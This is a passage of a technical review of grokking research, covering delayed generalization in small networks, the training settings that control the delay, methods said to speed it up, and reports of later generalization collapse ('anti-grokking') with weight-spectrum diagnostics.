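The set $P$ contains all pairs of training examples with the same sum, $i+j = m+n$. The embeddings behave like particles that attract one another into a regular arrangement, and the training examples determine which forces act between them.

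The theory predicts how much data the network needs. For the numbers 0 to 9, it puts the critical training fraction at about 0.4, or 22 of the 55 possible pairs. Counting equations roughly explains this value. Eight independent equations fix ten positions along a line, apart from an overall shift and scale. A random set of 22 pairs supplies about eight equations on average, since each sum that appears $k$ times gives $k-1$ of them. Trained networks showed a transition at about the same fraction. Above it, the slowest-fading irregularity in the arrangement determines the time needed, which falls as the training set grows. The prediction matched the trend in real training but not the exact number of steps.

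Liu and colleagues also trained networks with many different settings and sorted the outcomes into four phases. They used 90% accuracy as the standard and allowed 100,000 steps:

| Phase | Fits the training set | Generalizes | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

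In the resulting phase diagrams, the grokking phase lies between the comprehension and memorization phases. If the decoder learns much faster than the embeddings, it can fit the training set before the embeddings become organized, and the network memorizes.

The theory explains the structured embeddings and the minimum amount of data needed to generalize well, but it doesn't predict the delay. It assumes a decoder that already fits the training set perfectly, so it has no memorizing phase. It also compares sums of embeddings by ordinary distance, which is the wrong measure for decoders that give the same answer for every point in a wedge of the plane. A transformer that learned addition modulo 53 arranged its embeddings in a circle as it generalized, so some of the theory applies to more realistic networks.

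### Which features will form?

Tian's theory of why general features form late also predicts what those features are. In the published version, *Li2* (2026), Tian divides the training of a two-layer network into three stages. The first is the early fit with random features. In the second, each hidden neuron learns on its own, and its weights $w$ climb toward a peak of an energy function:

$$\mathcal{E}(w) = \tfrac12\,\lVert \tilde Y^\top \sigma(Xw)\rVert^2$$

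The rows of $X$ are the inputs, $\sigma$ is the neuron's response function, and $\tilde Y$ lists the correct answers with their average subtracted. The energy is high when the neuron's output varies closely with the correct answer.

Tian proved that for modular addition with an odd modulus and squaring neurons, every peak is a wave of a single frequency, and all the peaks are equally high. The theory thus derives the Fourier features from the training process. The equal heights also make it unsurprising that networks with different starting weights end up with different key frequencies. In the third stage, neurons with similar features push one another apart, and the gradient shifts toward features that the network still lacks.

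This theory is much closer to real grokking than the linear models, because it includes early memorization, learned waves and a minimum amount of data. Its weak point is that it relies on weight decay, while Gromov's two-layer networks grokked without any. It also applies only to networks that are wide, but not so wide that their features stop changing.

### An abrupt switch or smooth growth?

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel compare the change in features to a first-order phase transition, such as water freezing, where two distinct states can exist together during the change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes the theory as two competing minima, one for memorizing and one for generalizing. As conditions change, the more stable minimum becomes the less stable one.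 Small, smooth training steps can then abruptly change what the network represents, with a mixed phase in which both states are present.

The theory accounts for both feature learning and the sharpness of the transition, but only in simplified two-layer networks. Other researchers compare grokking to the slow settling of glass, which involves no phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) points out that a late, sharp change doesn't by itself establish a phase transition of any particular kind. It proposes measuring how the change depends on the system's size, and ruling out a smooth crossover before testing whether the transition is first-order.

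Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, show how smooth growth could look abrupt. Their theory covers networks trained with squared error and weight decay. As in Tian's theory, weight decay leaves a small error after the early fit. For a two-layer network, the share of the target still missing along a given direction is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{K+2\lambda}$$

where $K$ is the strength of the neural tangent kernel in that direction. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the network misses 2% of the target where $K = 1$, but 67% where $K = 0.01$. The remaining error is therefore largest where the current features are weakest. It then strengthens the kernel in that direction:

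$$\dot K = 2\lambda\left(\frac{a\,y}{K+2\lambda} - K\right)$$

Here $y$ is the size of the target along the direction and $a$ is how strongly the error drives the kernel. $K$ grows smoothly, but each test answer becomes correct only when the correct logit exceeds the highest wrong one. If many answers become correct at similar values of $K$, test accuracy jumps. If weight decay is too strong, $K$ levels off too low and the network never generalizes.

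Pracher and colleagues tested this on 7,560 two-layer networks learning addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to their product, as predicted, and transformers showed the same pattern. But the researchers fitted the theory's other quantities to the results instead of measuring them, and the derivation follows only a single direction, with $a$ held constant.

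The timing is also weak evidence for feature learning, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge, because ridge regression shows the same inverse relationship even though its features are fixed. Their direct measurements of the kernel are stronger evidence because they show a change that a model with fixed features can't produce. In a network learning addition modulo 97, wave patterns in the kernel strengthened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy had already leveled off for much of that time.

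## Which settings control the delay, and how can it be shortened?

Several of the solvable models predict that halving weight decay doubles the delay. Trained networks follow this rule over a limited range. A small cut in the training data can lengthen the delay just as much. Some changes shorten the delay but lengthen the total time from the start of training to generalization.

### Training data

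Power and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of the table for $S_5$, which has 14,400 entries. When the training fraction was around 25% to 30%, removing another 1% of the table from the training set increased the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make generalization take five to eight times as long. The networks still fit the training set within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and usually sooner when they had less data, so almost all the extra time came after that point. Test accuracy still reached 100% over a range of training fractions, so longer training can make up for some missing data.

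The amount of data needed also depends on the operation. Operations that don't depend on the order of the inputs, such as $x^2+y^2$, tended to need less data than similar ones that do. Networks even learned a mixed rule that divides $x$ by $y$ when $y$ is odd and subtracts when $y$ is even. They never learned the cubic $x^3+xy^2+y$ within the limit of 100,000 steps, though they might have with more training.

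More data doesn't always speed up learning. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports on small transformers trained to fill in a scoring table that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. Each input is two five-letter strings, and an answer counts as correct only if all 36 numbers in the table are right. The networks generalized in the fewest steps at an intermediate dataset size, and larger datasets slowed them down. On three-digit multiplication, extra data helped at first and then made little difference.

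At the dataset sizes where extra data slowed learning, training and test accuracy rose almost together, so the extra data lengthened the total time to generalize rather than the grokking delay. To look for a cause, So and colleagues turned to cellular automata, rows of on-off cells that change according to their neighbors' states. Under one update rule, no single input cell predicts the output on average, but a small random sample contains chance imbalances that act as partial hints, and these imbalances weaken as the sample grows. When the researchers deliberately put imbalances into the training data, networks generalized faster to balanced test data. This is good evidence for this explanation in the automata, but the researchers did not run the same test on DNA sequences.

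### Wrong answers in the training data

Doshi and colleagues found that networks can generalize even when many of their training answers are wrong, and that weight decay can make them ignore the wrong answers. Two other forms of regularization had a similar effect. Dropout, like weight decay, turned memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output using its average and spread over a batch of examples, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their influence.

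Networks tolerated more wrong answers in the training data when the training set was larger. With plenty of data, they gave the true answer to some corrupted examples even without regularization. They memorized everything and did no better than guessing on the test set when there was very little data or very many of the answers were wrong.

Very strong weight decay also caused failures. Some networks generalized and then lost accuracy on both the training and test sets because their weights shrank almost to zero. Doshi and colleagues saw this only with adaptive optimizers such as AdamW and with neurons whose output grows faster than their input, such as those that square it.

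### Weight decay and learning rate

On $S_5$, networks trained with a weight decay of 1 needed less than half as much data to generalize within 100,000 steps as networks trained with most of the other changes that Power and colleagues tried. Pulling the weights toward their starting values instead of toward zero also worked, though not quite as well, so small weights can't account for the whole benefit. Adding noise to the updates helped too. The learning rate had to stay within a range spanning about a factor of 10.

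In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa varied weight decay more finely. They trained a plain four-layer network on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, using gradient descent with momentum. The average delay was 220,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.0001, about 45,300 at 0.0005 and about 25,300 at 0.001. The product of delay and weight decay is nearly constant (22 to 25), as the theories predict. At 0.002, the network could no longer fit the training set. The paper describes a narrow "Goldilocks" range of weight decay, but only the upper limit is sharp. As weight decay decreases below that limit, networks take longer to generalize, until they no longer do so within the 400,000-step run.

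Transformers trained with AdamW grokked at every weight decay tested from 0.1 to 5, but the delay showed no clear trend above 0.5. Three runs per setting were too few to find the best value. At a weight decay of 5, the delay averaged 24,000 steps over three runs but 50,800 over five. The five-run average at a weight decay of 1 was also 50,800.

This matters for the paper's comparison of architectures. The abstract reports that transformers had delays only 1.11 times as long as those of plain networks. The main text revises the ratio to 1.90 and attributes the earlier figure to a poor choice of weight decay for the transformer. But the transformer's average delay did not improve with the new setting. The ratio grew because the plain network's delay fell from 45,600 to 26,800 steps.

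Weight decay values are also hard to compare between optimizers. The best value in these tests was 5,000 times larger for the transformer, but at each step weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. That product was about 170 times larger for the transformer, before allowing for momentum.

### Network size, depth and starting weights

Small networks can generalize with no delay because they memorize slowly, as Song and Ye found on modular division. That doesn't mean that they generalize sooner. For a network with $P$ weights, the measured time to generalize was roughly proportional to $P^{-1.11}$, so doubling the size cut the time by more than half. For division modulo 113, the formulas that Song and Ye fitted to their results give:

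| Weights | Epochs to generalize | Epochs to memorize random data |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 124 | 212 |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | 7 |

The larger network has a delay but generalizes in a sixth of the epochs the smaller one needs. Each of its epochs takes about five times as much computation, so the total computation is nearly the same. Choosing a small network therefore removes the delay but does not make generalization much less computationally demanding.

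Results on depth are harder to interpret because they also depend on other settings. Manir and Rupa report that two-layer networks usually grokked, four-layer networks failed to in all five runs, and eight-layer networks grokked in three of five when they had extra connections and normalization to stabilize training. They conclude that deeper networks need such stabilizing. But their four-layer networks grokked without it in all five runs after they doubled the width, tripled the learning rate and cut weight decay to a quarter, so the earlier failures were due to the original settings rather than depth.

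The effect of the neurons' activation function also depends on other settings. With the lighter weight decay, the delay was 4.3 times as long in ReLU networks as in networks using GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. With the stronger weight decay, GELU networks never grokked, while ReLU networks grokked in two of five runs.

Smaller starting weights or a smaller output scale removed the delay in several experiments, including those of Liu and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues. But Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, still saw grokking on modular addition after carefully tuning the size of the starting weights. Song and Ye also varied that size, but too few of their runs gave usable results to settle the question.

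| Setting | Usual effect | Exceptions and disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction | More data shortens the delay, most steeply near the minimum | So and colleagues found slower learning with very large datasets on one task |
| Wrong answers | Networks need more data | Regularization can make them ignore the errors |
| Weight decay | Delay is inversely proportional to it, up to a limit | No clear trend for strong weight decay in transformers; some networks grok without any |
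| Learning rate | Higher rates speed up generalization | Above a certain rate, training becomes unstable or fails |
| Network size | Small networks have no delay | Larger networks still generalize in fewer epochs |
| Depth and response function | No consistent effect | Results reverse when weight decay, width and learning rate change |
| Starting weights and output scale | Smaller values shorten the delay | Xu, Ni and colleagues could not remove it this way |

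### Amplifying slow gradients

The best-known method for speeding up grokking changes the gradients. In Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, the starting point is that each weight's gradient has a part that changes quickly from step to step and a part that changes slowly. The researchers suggest that the fast part leads to memorizing and the slow part to generalizing. Their method keeps a running average $\mu$ of the gradient $g$ and adds an amplified copy of it before the optimizer takes its step:

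$$\mu_t = \alpha\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,g_t, \qquad \hat g_t = g_t + \rho\,\mu_t$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far back the average reaches and $\rho$ sets the amplification. The main run used $\alpha = 0.98$ and $\rho = 2$, which triples a constant gradient but increases a gradient that changes sign at every step by only about 2%.

On multiplication modulo 97, the unmodified optimizer took 39,890 steps to reach 95% test accuracy, and Grokfast took 910. Computing time also fell by a factor of 44, from 5,984 seconds to 137. Another version of Grokfast, which averages the last 100 gradients, took 790 steps, but each step took 2.4 times as long and all 100 gradients had to be stored.

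Much of this speedup comes from a weak baseline. Lee and colleagues tuned Grokfast and added weight decay, while their baseline was apparently plain Adam without it. Without weight decay, the 100-gradient version took 2,940 steps, so the speedup was 14-fold instead of 50-fold. They tested the same small amount of weight decay without Grokfast and found it made training unstable, but testing that one amount is not the same as tuning the baseline. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) reports that ordinary AdamW reached 95% on the same operation in about 2,250 steps, although with a smaller transformer.

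The explanation in terms of fast and slow parts is also incomplete. When Lee and colleagues used only the slow part, training became unstable and did not converge. If the fast part only encouraged memorizing, removing it should have helped.

*NeuralGrok* (2025) replaces the fixed formula with a small auxiliary network that learns how to transform the gradients. Training adjusts this network to reduce the loss on a held-back part of the training set.

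### Equalizing gradient directions

The gradient for a weight matrix combines several perpendicular directions of change, each with its own strength. In matrix form,

$$G = U\Sigma V^\top \;\longrightarrow\; UV^\top$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the strengths, known as singular values. The arrow sets them all to 1, so that training moves equally fast in every direction.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, argue that grokking is slow because some of these directions are much weaker than others. Their simplest example is a linear classifier with two inputs, one of which is weak, meaning that it varies little. The training points lie far from the boundary between the classes, so the model can separate them before it has corrected its weight on the weak input. The test points lie close to the boundary, so classifying them correctly depends on that weight. If the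 weak input has variance $\varepsilon$, plain gradient descent takes time of order $1/\varepsilon$ to generalize from large starting weights, but only of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ from small ones. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, these times are about 1,000 and 7, ignoring constant factors. Equalizing the strength of the directions removes the dependence on $\varepsilon$.

On modular addition and multiplication, networks trained this way generalized after only a few epochs, while networks trained with plain gradient descent had a long plateau. Plain gradient descent is a weak baseline, however, because it is slow on these tasks and most researchers use AdamW instead.

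A better test compares AdamW with Muon, an optimizer that some developers use for language models. Muon rescales a running average of the gradients so that it is about equally large in every direction. Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, found that the mean time to grok was 153 epochs with AdamW and 103 with Muon. They counted epochs but not computing time, did not report the learning rates, and used 50% to 80% of each table for training, a range in which delays are short anyway.

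Wang then tested Muon's components separately on addition modulo 97. AdamW took an average of 2,372 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. Full Muon took 1,856, equalizing alone took 1,744, and Muon's other component, which scales updates by matrix shape, took 3,088. The speedup therefore comes from equalizing. In a second set of eight runs per method, Muon took 33.3 seconds and AdamW took 40.2, so Muon took 17% less time.

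Changing the learning rate had a larger effect than changing the optimizer. Tripling it cut the time AdamW took to reach 95% accuracy from 2,381 steps to 838. At that rate, Muon was slightly slower, at 881 steps. But accuracy then repeatedly fell below 95%, and it stayed above that level permanently only from step 7,769 with AdamW and step 6,631 with Muon.

The step at which a network first reaches an accuracy threshold can be misleading, because its accuracy may later fall. Muon normally repeats a short calculation five times to equalize the size of its updates across directions. Wang found that a version with one repetition and no scaling reached 95% accuracy soonest, at 1,395 steps, but its accuracy later collapsed in six of eight runs, sometimes to below 40%.

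Muon's advantage over AdamW also depended on the task. On subtraction, Muon took 8,925 steps and AdamW took 5,850. Wang attributes this to Muon's scaling component and says that both versions without it beat AdamW. However, the one with the usual five repetitions took 6,230 steps, which is slower than AdamW.

### Starting with a better embedding

Xu, Ni and colleagues shortened the delay by changing how the network represents its inputs. They tested several fixed encodings of the numbers by training a plain network on a quarter of the table for addition modulo 113. With sine and cosine waves, the network memorized and generalized at the same time. With binary codes, it improved steadily. When each number had its own unrelated symbol, or a general-purpose embedding from an OpenAI language model, the network generalized late and suddenly.

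Researchers don't usually know a good encoding in advance, so the team's method, GrokTransfer, learns one cheaply:

1. Train a small network on the same training set until it begins to generalize.
2. Copy its embedding table $A$ into the large network and multiply it by a random matrix $B$ to reach the right width.
3. Train the large network, including $A$ and $B$.

In the main transformer test, the small network had reached only 30% test accuracy when the team copied its embeddings into an eight-layer transformer. Training took 3 seconds for the small network and 71 seconds for the large one, about a fifth of the 393 seconds needed to train the large one from scratch. In a separate test on a two-layer transformer, the gap between 95% training and 95% test accuracy was 46 epochs with GrokTransfer and 1,119 with Grokfast.

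The tests on plain networks used a stronger baseline than most work on grokking. Xu, Ni and colleagues searched for the starting scale, learning rate and weight decay that reached 99% test accuracy fastest. Networks trained from scratch with these settings still had a pronounced delay, which GrokTransfer nearly removed.

The small network has to generalize first, though. Embeddings copied before it had grokked gave poor results, so the method moves the delay to a network that takes less compute to train. The small network must also be able to learn part of the rule from the same data.

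### Turning grokking on and off

Experimenters can produce grokking on arithmetic with weak weight decay and a training fraction just above the minimum needed to generalize. On ordinary data, they usually also have to start with larger weights and discard most of the training examples, as in *Omnigrok*.

Researchers can prevent the delay by using more training data, reducing the output scale, or raising weight decay while checking that the network still fits its training set. They can also limit the weight norm, at least in networks without layer normalization. StableMax and the perpendicular gradient can help a network generalize without weight decay.

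Lyle and colleagues showed that raising the learning rate partway through a run can also trigger grokking. They then gradually lowered the rate to keep accuracy stable.

### Do the speedups carry over to ordinary tasks?

The reported speedups come from comparisons of very different quality:

| Method | Baseline | Speedup in steps | Speedup in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokfast | Adam, apparently without weight decay | 44 times | 44 times |
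| Muon | AdamW at the same learning rate | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| GrokTransfer | The same transformer trained from scratch | Not reported | 5.3 times |
| Egalitarian gradient descent | Plain gradient descent | A few epochs instead of a long plateau | Not reported |

These figures reveal little about ordinary training, because the tasks were chosen for their long delays. Lee and colleagues also tried Grokfast on handwritten digits, movie reviews and molecules, but with small training sets and enlarged starting weights in all three cases. On the digits, the time to generalize fell 22-fold and final accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. They report measuring the time to 95% test accuracy, but neither network reached that level, so the 22-fold figure must rest on some other threshold. On movie reviews, the best accuracy rose from 84% to 90%. Grokfast might not help a network trained on all the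 available data with ordinary starting weights.

Faster grokking may also save little energy if it still comes late. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher, 2026) found no noticeable rise in accuracy per unit of energy when networks trained on arithmetic and handwritten digits grokked. However, this measure divides accuracy by all the energy used since training began, so it favors early gains.

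The best evidence that controlling the learning rate and weight norm helps beyond grokking comes from networks that train first on part of a dataset and later on all of it. These networks often generalize worse than ones that have all the data from the start. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 10% or 50% of the CIFAR-10 images for the first 70 epochs, then added the rest. When they raised the learning rate again after adding the remaining images, and kept the weight norm from growing, the networks did as well as those trained on all the images from the start.

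Results on Atari games were mixed. When the network updated once every four moves, repeatedly raising the learning rate ended up working about as well as lowering it once. When it updated after every move, repeated increases helped in several games but made training unstable in others. Stopping the increases early in training and then keeping the rate low gave large, consistent improvements.

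## Does generalization last once it is reached?

A network that has grokked can later lose much of its test accuracy, even though its data and training settings stay the same. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a small network about ten times longer than it needed to generalize and found this decline, which they named anti-grokking. The evidence so far comes from a handful of unusual training runs by these two researchers.

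### Ten million steps on 1,000 images

The network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit. As in Golechha's experiments, its starting weights were eight times the usual size. Prakash and Martin used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0005, no weight decay, squared-error loss and 64-bit arithmetic. With batches of 200 images, a pass through the training set took five steps, so the network processed each image 2 million times.

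Training accuracy leveled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy peaked at about step 1 million and had fallen to about 50% by step 10 million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Random guessing would score 10%, so the network still recognized many digits. The follow-up paper, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, adds a run with starting weights four times the usual size. In that run, test accuracy averaged 89% while the network generalized and 62% after the decline began.

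The follow-up also reports anti-grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97% during generalization and 68% afterward. The abstract describes this as a fall "back to chance", but chance accuracy on this task is below 1%.

In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) added a third task, in which an eight-layer language model learned invented facts and had to combine pairs of them. The model's test accuracy also declined late in a run of 1.5 million steps, while its training accuracy stayed mostly perfect.

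The researchers also looked at what had gone wrong in the MNIST network. Some of its first-layer neurons now had input weights that looked like drawings of digits. When they fed the network random noise with the same mean and variance as the images, it classified the noise as a "5" almost every time. They concluded that the network's output had come to depend on the overall magnitude of the input instead of the shape of the digit.

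### The tail exponent alpha

Prakash and Martin wanted a way to detect the collapse from the weights alone, without any test data. For a layer with an $N \times M$ weight matrix $W$, they calculate the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of

$$X = \frac{1}{N} W^\top W$$

Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer responds to inputs along one direction. In trained networks, the largest eigenvalues often follow a power law, so that their density is

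$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

Eigenvalues ten times as large are 10,000 times as rare if $\alpha$ is 4, but only 100 times as rare if $\alpha$ is 2. In the second case the distribution has a heavy tail, so a few directions can dominate the layer.

To fit $\alpha$, a program called WeightWatcher must set where the tail begins. For each possible starting point, it finds the exponent that makes the eigenvalues above that point most probable. It then keeps the starting point whose fitted curve is closest to the data. The fitted $\alpha$ is very sensitive to the starting point, and each hidden layer in the MNIST network has at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues to fit.

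According to the theory behind the measure, a layer with $\alpha$ above about 5 or 6 is nearly random. Values from 2 up to that threshold are associated with good generalization, with 2 being ideal, and values below 2 are a sign of overfitting.

| Weights | Before generalization | While generalizing | After the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
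| Modular addition, average of eight matrices | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

### Did alpha give a warning?

The first paper presents $\alpha$ as an early warning and reports that it fell below 2 before and during the drop in test accuracy. The follow-up treats $\alpha$ as a secondary signal and reports in one place that it fell below 2 just *after* the significant drop. The timing is therefore too uncertain to call $\alpha$ a warning.

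The threshold of 2 also fails on modular addition. Four of the transformer's eight weight matrices had an $\alpha$ below 2 when it generalized best, and none did after the decline. A researcher relying on the threshold would have stopped the run at its best point and, had it continued, would have seen nothing wrong after the decline. The average $\alpha$ after the decline was also close to the average before generalization, so the researcher could not have used it to tell a network that had stopped generalizing from one that had not yet started.

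Prakash and Martin compared $\alpha$ with weight norm and Golechha's three progress measures on MNIST. Activation sparsity kept rising through the collapse, and local circuit complexity stayed low. Absolute weight entropy fell sharply, even though Golechha had linked such a fall to generalization. In the run with smaller starting weights, weight norm rose from an average of 17 during generalization to 28 afterward. But there is no known threshold at which weight norm indicates a collapse, and without weight decay it grows throughout training anyway.

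The follow-up's main signal is what Prakash and Martin call a correlation trap. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any learned arrangement but keeps the values. If the values are ordinary random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, and $N$ is at least $M$, the eigenvalues should not go much above

$$\lambda_+ = \sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{M/N}\right)^2$$

An eigenvalue well beyond this limit is a trap. Shuffling changes the positions of the weights but not their values, so a trap means that some weights have become unusually large. One first-layer weight in the collapsed MNIST network had reached about −14.8. In the modular addition transformer, the researchers found no traps before or during generalization, and an average of 4.9 per matrix after the decline.

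Traps are a more consistent sign of the decline than $\alpha$, but it is less clear that they cause it. They also appeared in an MNIST network with weight decay, whose test accuracy barely fell. The third paper tries to separate harmful traps from benign ones by replacing each with a random vector. However, it counts a trap as harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, and replacing most traps lowered accuracy or barely changed it.

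Prakash and Martin also found many traps, and many layers with $\alpha$ below 2, in OpenAI's large open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish harmful overfitting.

### Other ways to lose generalization

Anti-grokking differs from ungrokking, in which a network stops generalizing after researchers cut the training data below a critical size, and from the short collapses that come with unstable training. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi studied these collapses in one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113 (*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, 2026). They used Muon for the inner weight matrices and AdamW for the embeddings and the last layer.

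In one run, training accuracy fell from 100% to 21% within ten steps, and test accuracy fell to 19%. Accuracy was back to 99.9% about 300 steps later. All nine Muon settings tested lost test accuracy at some point after grokking. Four of the seven AdamW settings that led to grokking also had collapses, so Muon can't be the only cause.

The collapsed networks still had the internal features needed for addition. Janati and colleagues fitted a new last layer to the features of each of five collapsed networks, using only training examples, and test accuracy returned to between 98.2% and 100%. The same procedure gave at most 1.1% on networks that had only memorized their training data, so the new layer was not learning addition by itself. In all five cases, a single bad update to the last layer had caused most of the damage.

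In anti-grokking, the loss of generalization may affect more than the last layer. In the modular addition transformer that Prakash and Martin studied, three key frequencies held 89% of the embedding's wave energy during generalization but only 12% after the decline. Fitting a new last layer to that network would show how much of the solution remains in the earlier layers.

| | Anti-grokking | Ungrokking | Unstable training |
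|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Unchanged | Cut below the critical size | Unchanged |
| Training accuracy | Stays perfect | Stays perfect on the remaining data | Often falls too |
| Course | Slow decline, over millions of steps on MNIST | Decline after the cut | Sudden fall, often with recovery |

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses "anti-grokking" in an unrelated sense, for a way of dividing the addition table on which a network never generalizes.

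### What prevents a collapse?

Weight decay helped on MNIST. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed nearly level. The language model's performance declined despite a weight decay of 0.001, but that was close to having no weight decay. At the model's learning rate of 0.0001, weight decay alone would have shrunk its weights by only 14% over the whole run. It would have shrunk the MNIST network's weights by more than that in 40,000 steps.

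More weight decay doesn't always help preserve generalization. The circuit efficiency theory predicts that weight decay drives ungrokking. Lyu and colleagues also constructed a case of "misgrokking", in which even weak weight decay makes a network lose generalization while its training data stays the same. They found that weight decay above a certain strength eventually makes training accuracy collapse too.

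Evidence on the learning rate comes from unstable training rather than anti-grokking. In the AdamW runs of Janati and colleagues, collapses became more severe as the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.01. But cutting Muon's learning rate to a tenth after grokking did not prevent collapse in any of five runs. The cut also weakened weight decay on the same matrices, so these runs did not test the effect of smaller steps alone. It is not yet known whether gradually lowering the learning rate would prevent anti-grokking.

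Higher numerical precision counteracts one cause of collapse. Liu and colleagues removed slingshots by calculating the loss in 64 bits. When Janati and colleagues switched five networks to a more accurate loss calculation at step 6,000, training and test accuracy did not collapse together in any of them through step 100,000. But when they added a form of normalization to the network, all four new runs collapsed around step 15,000 despite the more accurate loss calculation. These collapses had a different cause, updates to the embeddings.

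Rounding in softmax can't explain the MNIST result, because that network used squared error and 64-bit arithmetic. Prakash and Martin leave open why the large weights form. One possibility is that AdamW keeps moving the weights even when gradients are tiny, with no weight decay to shrink them. Repeating the run with plain gradient descent would help test this.

Janati and colleagues had more success with freezing part of the network. They froze the embeddings and the last layer about 2,000 steps after grokking, and no measurement of test accuracy fell below 95% in five runs totaling 451,400 further steps. This method only makes sense once the network has found a solution that generalizes.

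### Have other groups seen anti-grokking?

All three reports of the late decline while training accuracy is perfect come from Prakash and Martin. They say the phases came in the same order with different random starting points, but they describe this only in words, and for the three tasks together rather than for each one.

Other researchers have cited the anti-grokking finding without testing it. Truong and colleagues note in their work on spectral entropy that their runs end well before the point where anti-grokking appeared. Truong (2026) cites the finding in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* as a reason to distrust measurements taken at the moment of grokking. Janati and colleagues studied collapses that are independent evidence that grokked networks can fail, but they distinguish these collapses from anti-grokking because training accuracy also fell.

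In training runs of more ordinary length, generalization can be quite stable. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that plain networks trained on multiplication modulo 97 averaged 100.0% test accuracy at step 30,000 and 99.7% at the end of training.

A network can keep changing even when its accuracy is steady. Truong measured the effective rank of the embedding table, which is roughly the number of directions it uses. In one plain network, the effective rank was about 48 when the network grokked and took tens of thousands more steps to settle at about 12. Researchers who want to study the finished solution therefore need to keep training after test accuracy jumps.

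### When to stop training

Stopping training when test performance levels off risks missing grokking, but keeping the final weights is also risky, because the network may have lost its ability to generalize by then (anti-grokking). Researchers can address both problems by saving copies of the network throughout a longer run and going back to the one that did best on held-out data. They should then measure its accuracy on a separate set of examples, because the score used to pick the best of many copies tends to overstate how well that copy performs.

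If test and training accuracy both fall suddenly, the network may recover without help, and the loss calculation and learning rate are the first things to check. If test accuracy declines slowly while training accuracy stays perfect, waiting is less likely to help, and it makes more sense to return to an earlier saved copy of the network and add weight decay.

Held-out data also make $\alpha$ and trap counts largely unnecessary for this decision. These measures would be most useful for a model released without its data or training history. But such a model has no earlier copy to compare it with, and the modular addition results show that a single value of $\alpha$ can be misleading.

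## What counts as grokking, and is it double descent?

Researchers need a definition to say when a network generalized or whether it later stopped generalizing, and papers on grokking use several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) stays close to the original meaning. Training accuracy becomes nearly perfect at time $t_{\text{train}}$, test accuracy does so only at a much later time $t_{\text{test}}$, and the ratio $t_{\text{test}}/t_{\text{train}}$ measures the delay. It is about 1,000 for the division run of Power and colleagues and about 10 for the main addition run of Nanda and colleagues.

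*Grokking vs. Learning* counts a run as grokking only if the ratio exceeds 2. The ratio is at most 2 for the network that Kumar and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23, so that run would not count. Song and Ye use a much looser criterion, under which any positive delay counts, even a single epoch, if it appears in all ten runs.

Papers also differ on what has to improve for a result to count as grokking. Humayun and colleagues (2024) extend the term to late gains in robustness, meaning accuracy on inputs altered slightly to fool the network.

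| | Narrow use | Broad use |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Test accuracy jumps (Power and colleagues, division) | Test loss falls late (Kumar and colleagues, quadratic target) |
| Training fit | The gradient of the training loss has vanished (Boursier and colleagues, regression) | Training loss is low but still falling (Kumar and colleagues, addition) |
| Length of delay | Many times the fitting time (Zhao) | Any positive delay (Song and Ye) |
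| Starting weights | Ordinary (Nanda and colleagues, addition) | Up to 9 times the usual size (*Omnigrok*, digits) |
| What improves | Accuracy on unseen examples (Power and colleagues) | Robustness to altered inputs (Humayun and colleagues) |

There is good reason to keep the enlarged starting weights in a separate category. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) points out that in the digit experiment these weights make the network's initial outputs far larger than 1, so some of the early test error may come from these initial outputs rather than from memorizing. By contrast, Vedantam and colleagues find delayed generalization in a linear classifier with arbitrary starting weights, and attribute the delay to the training data.

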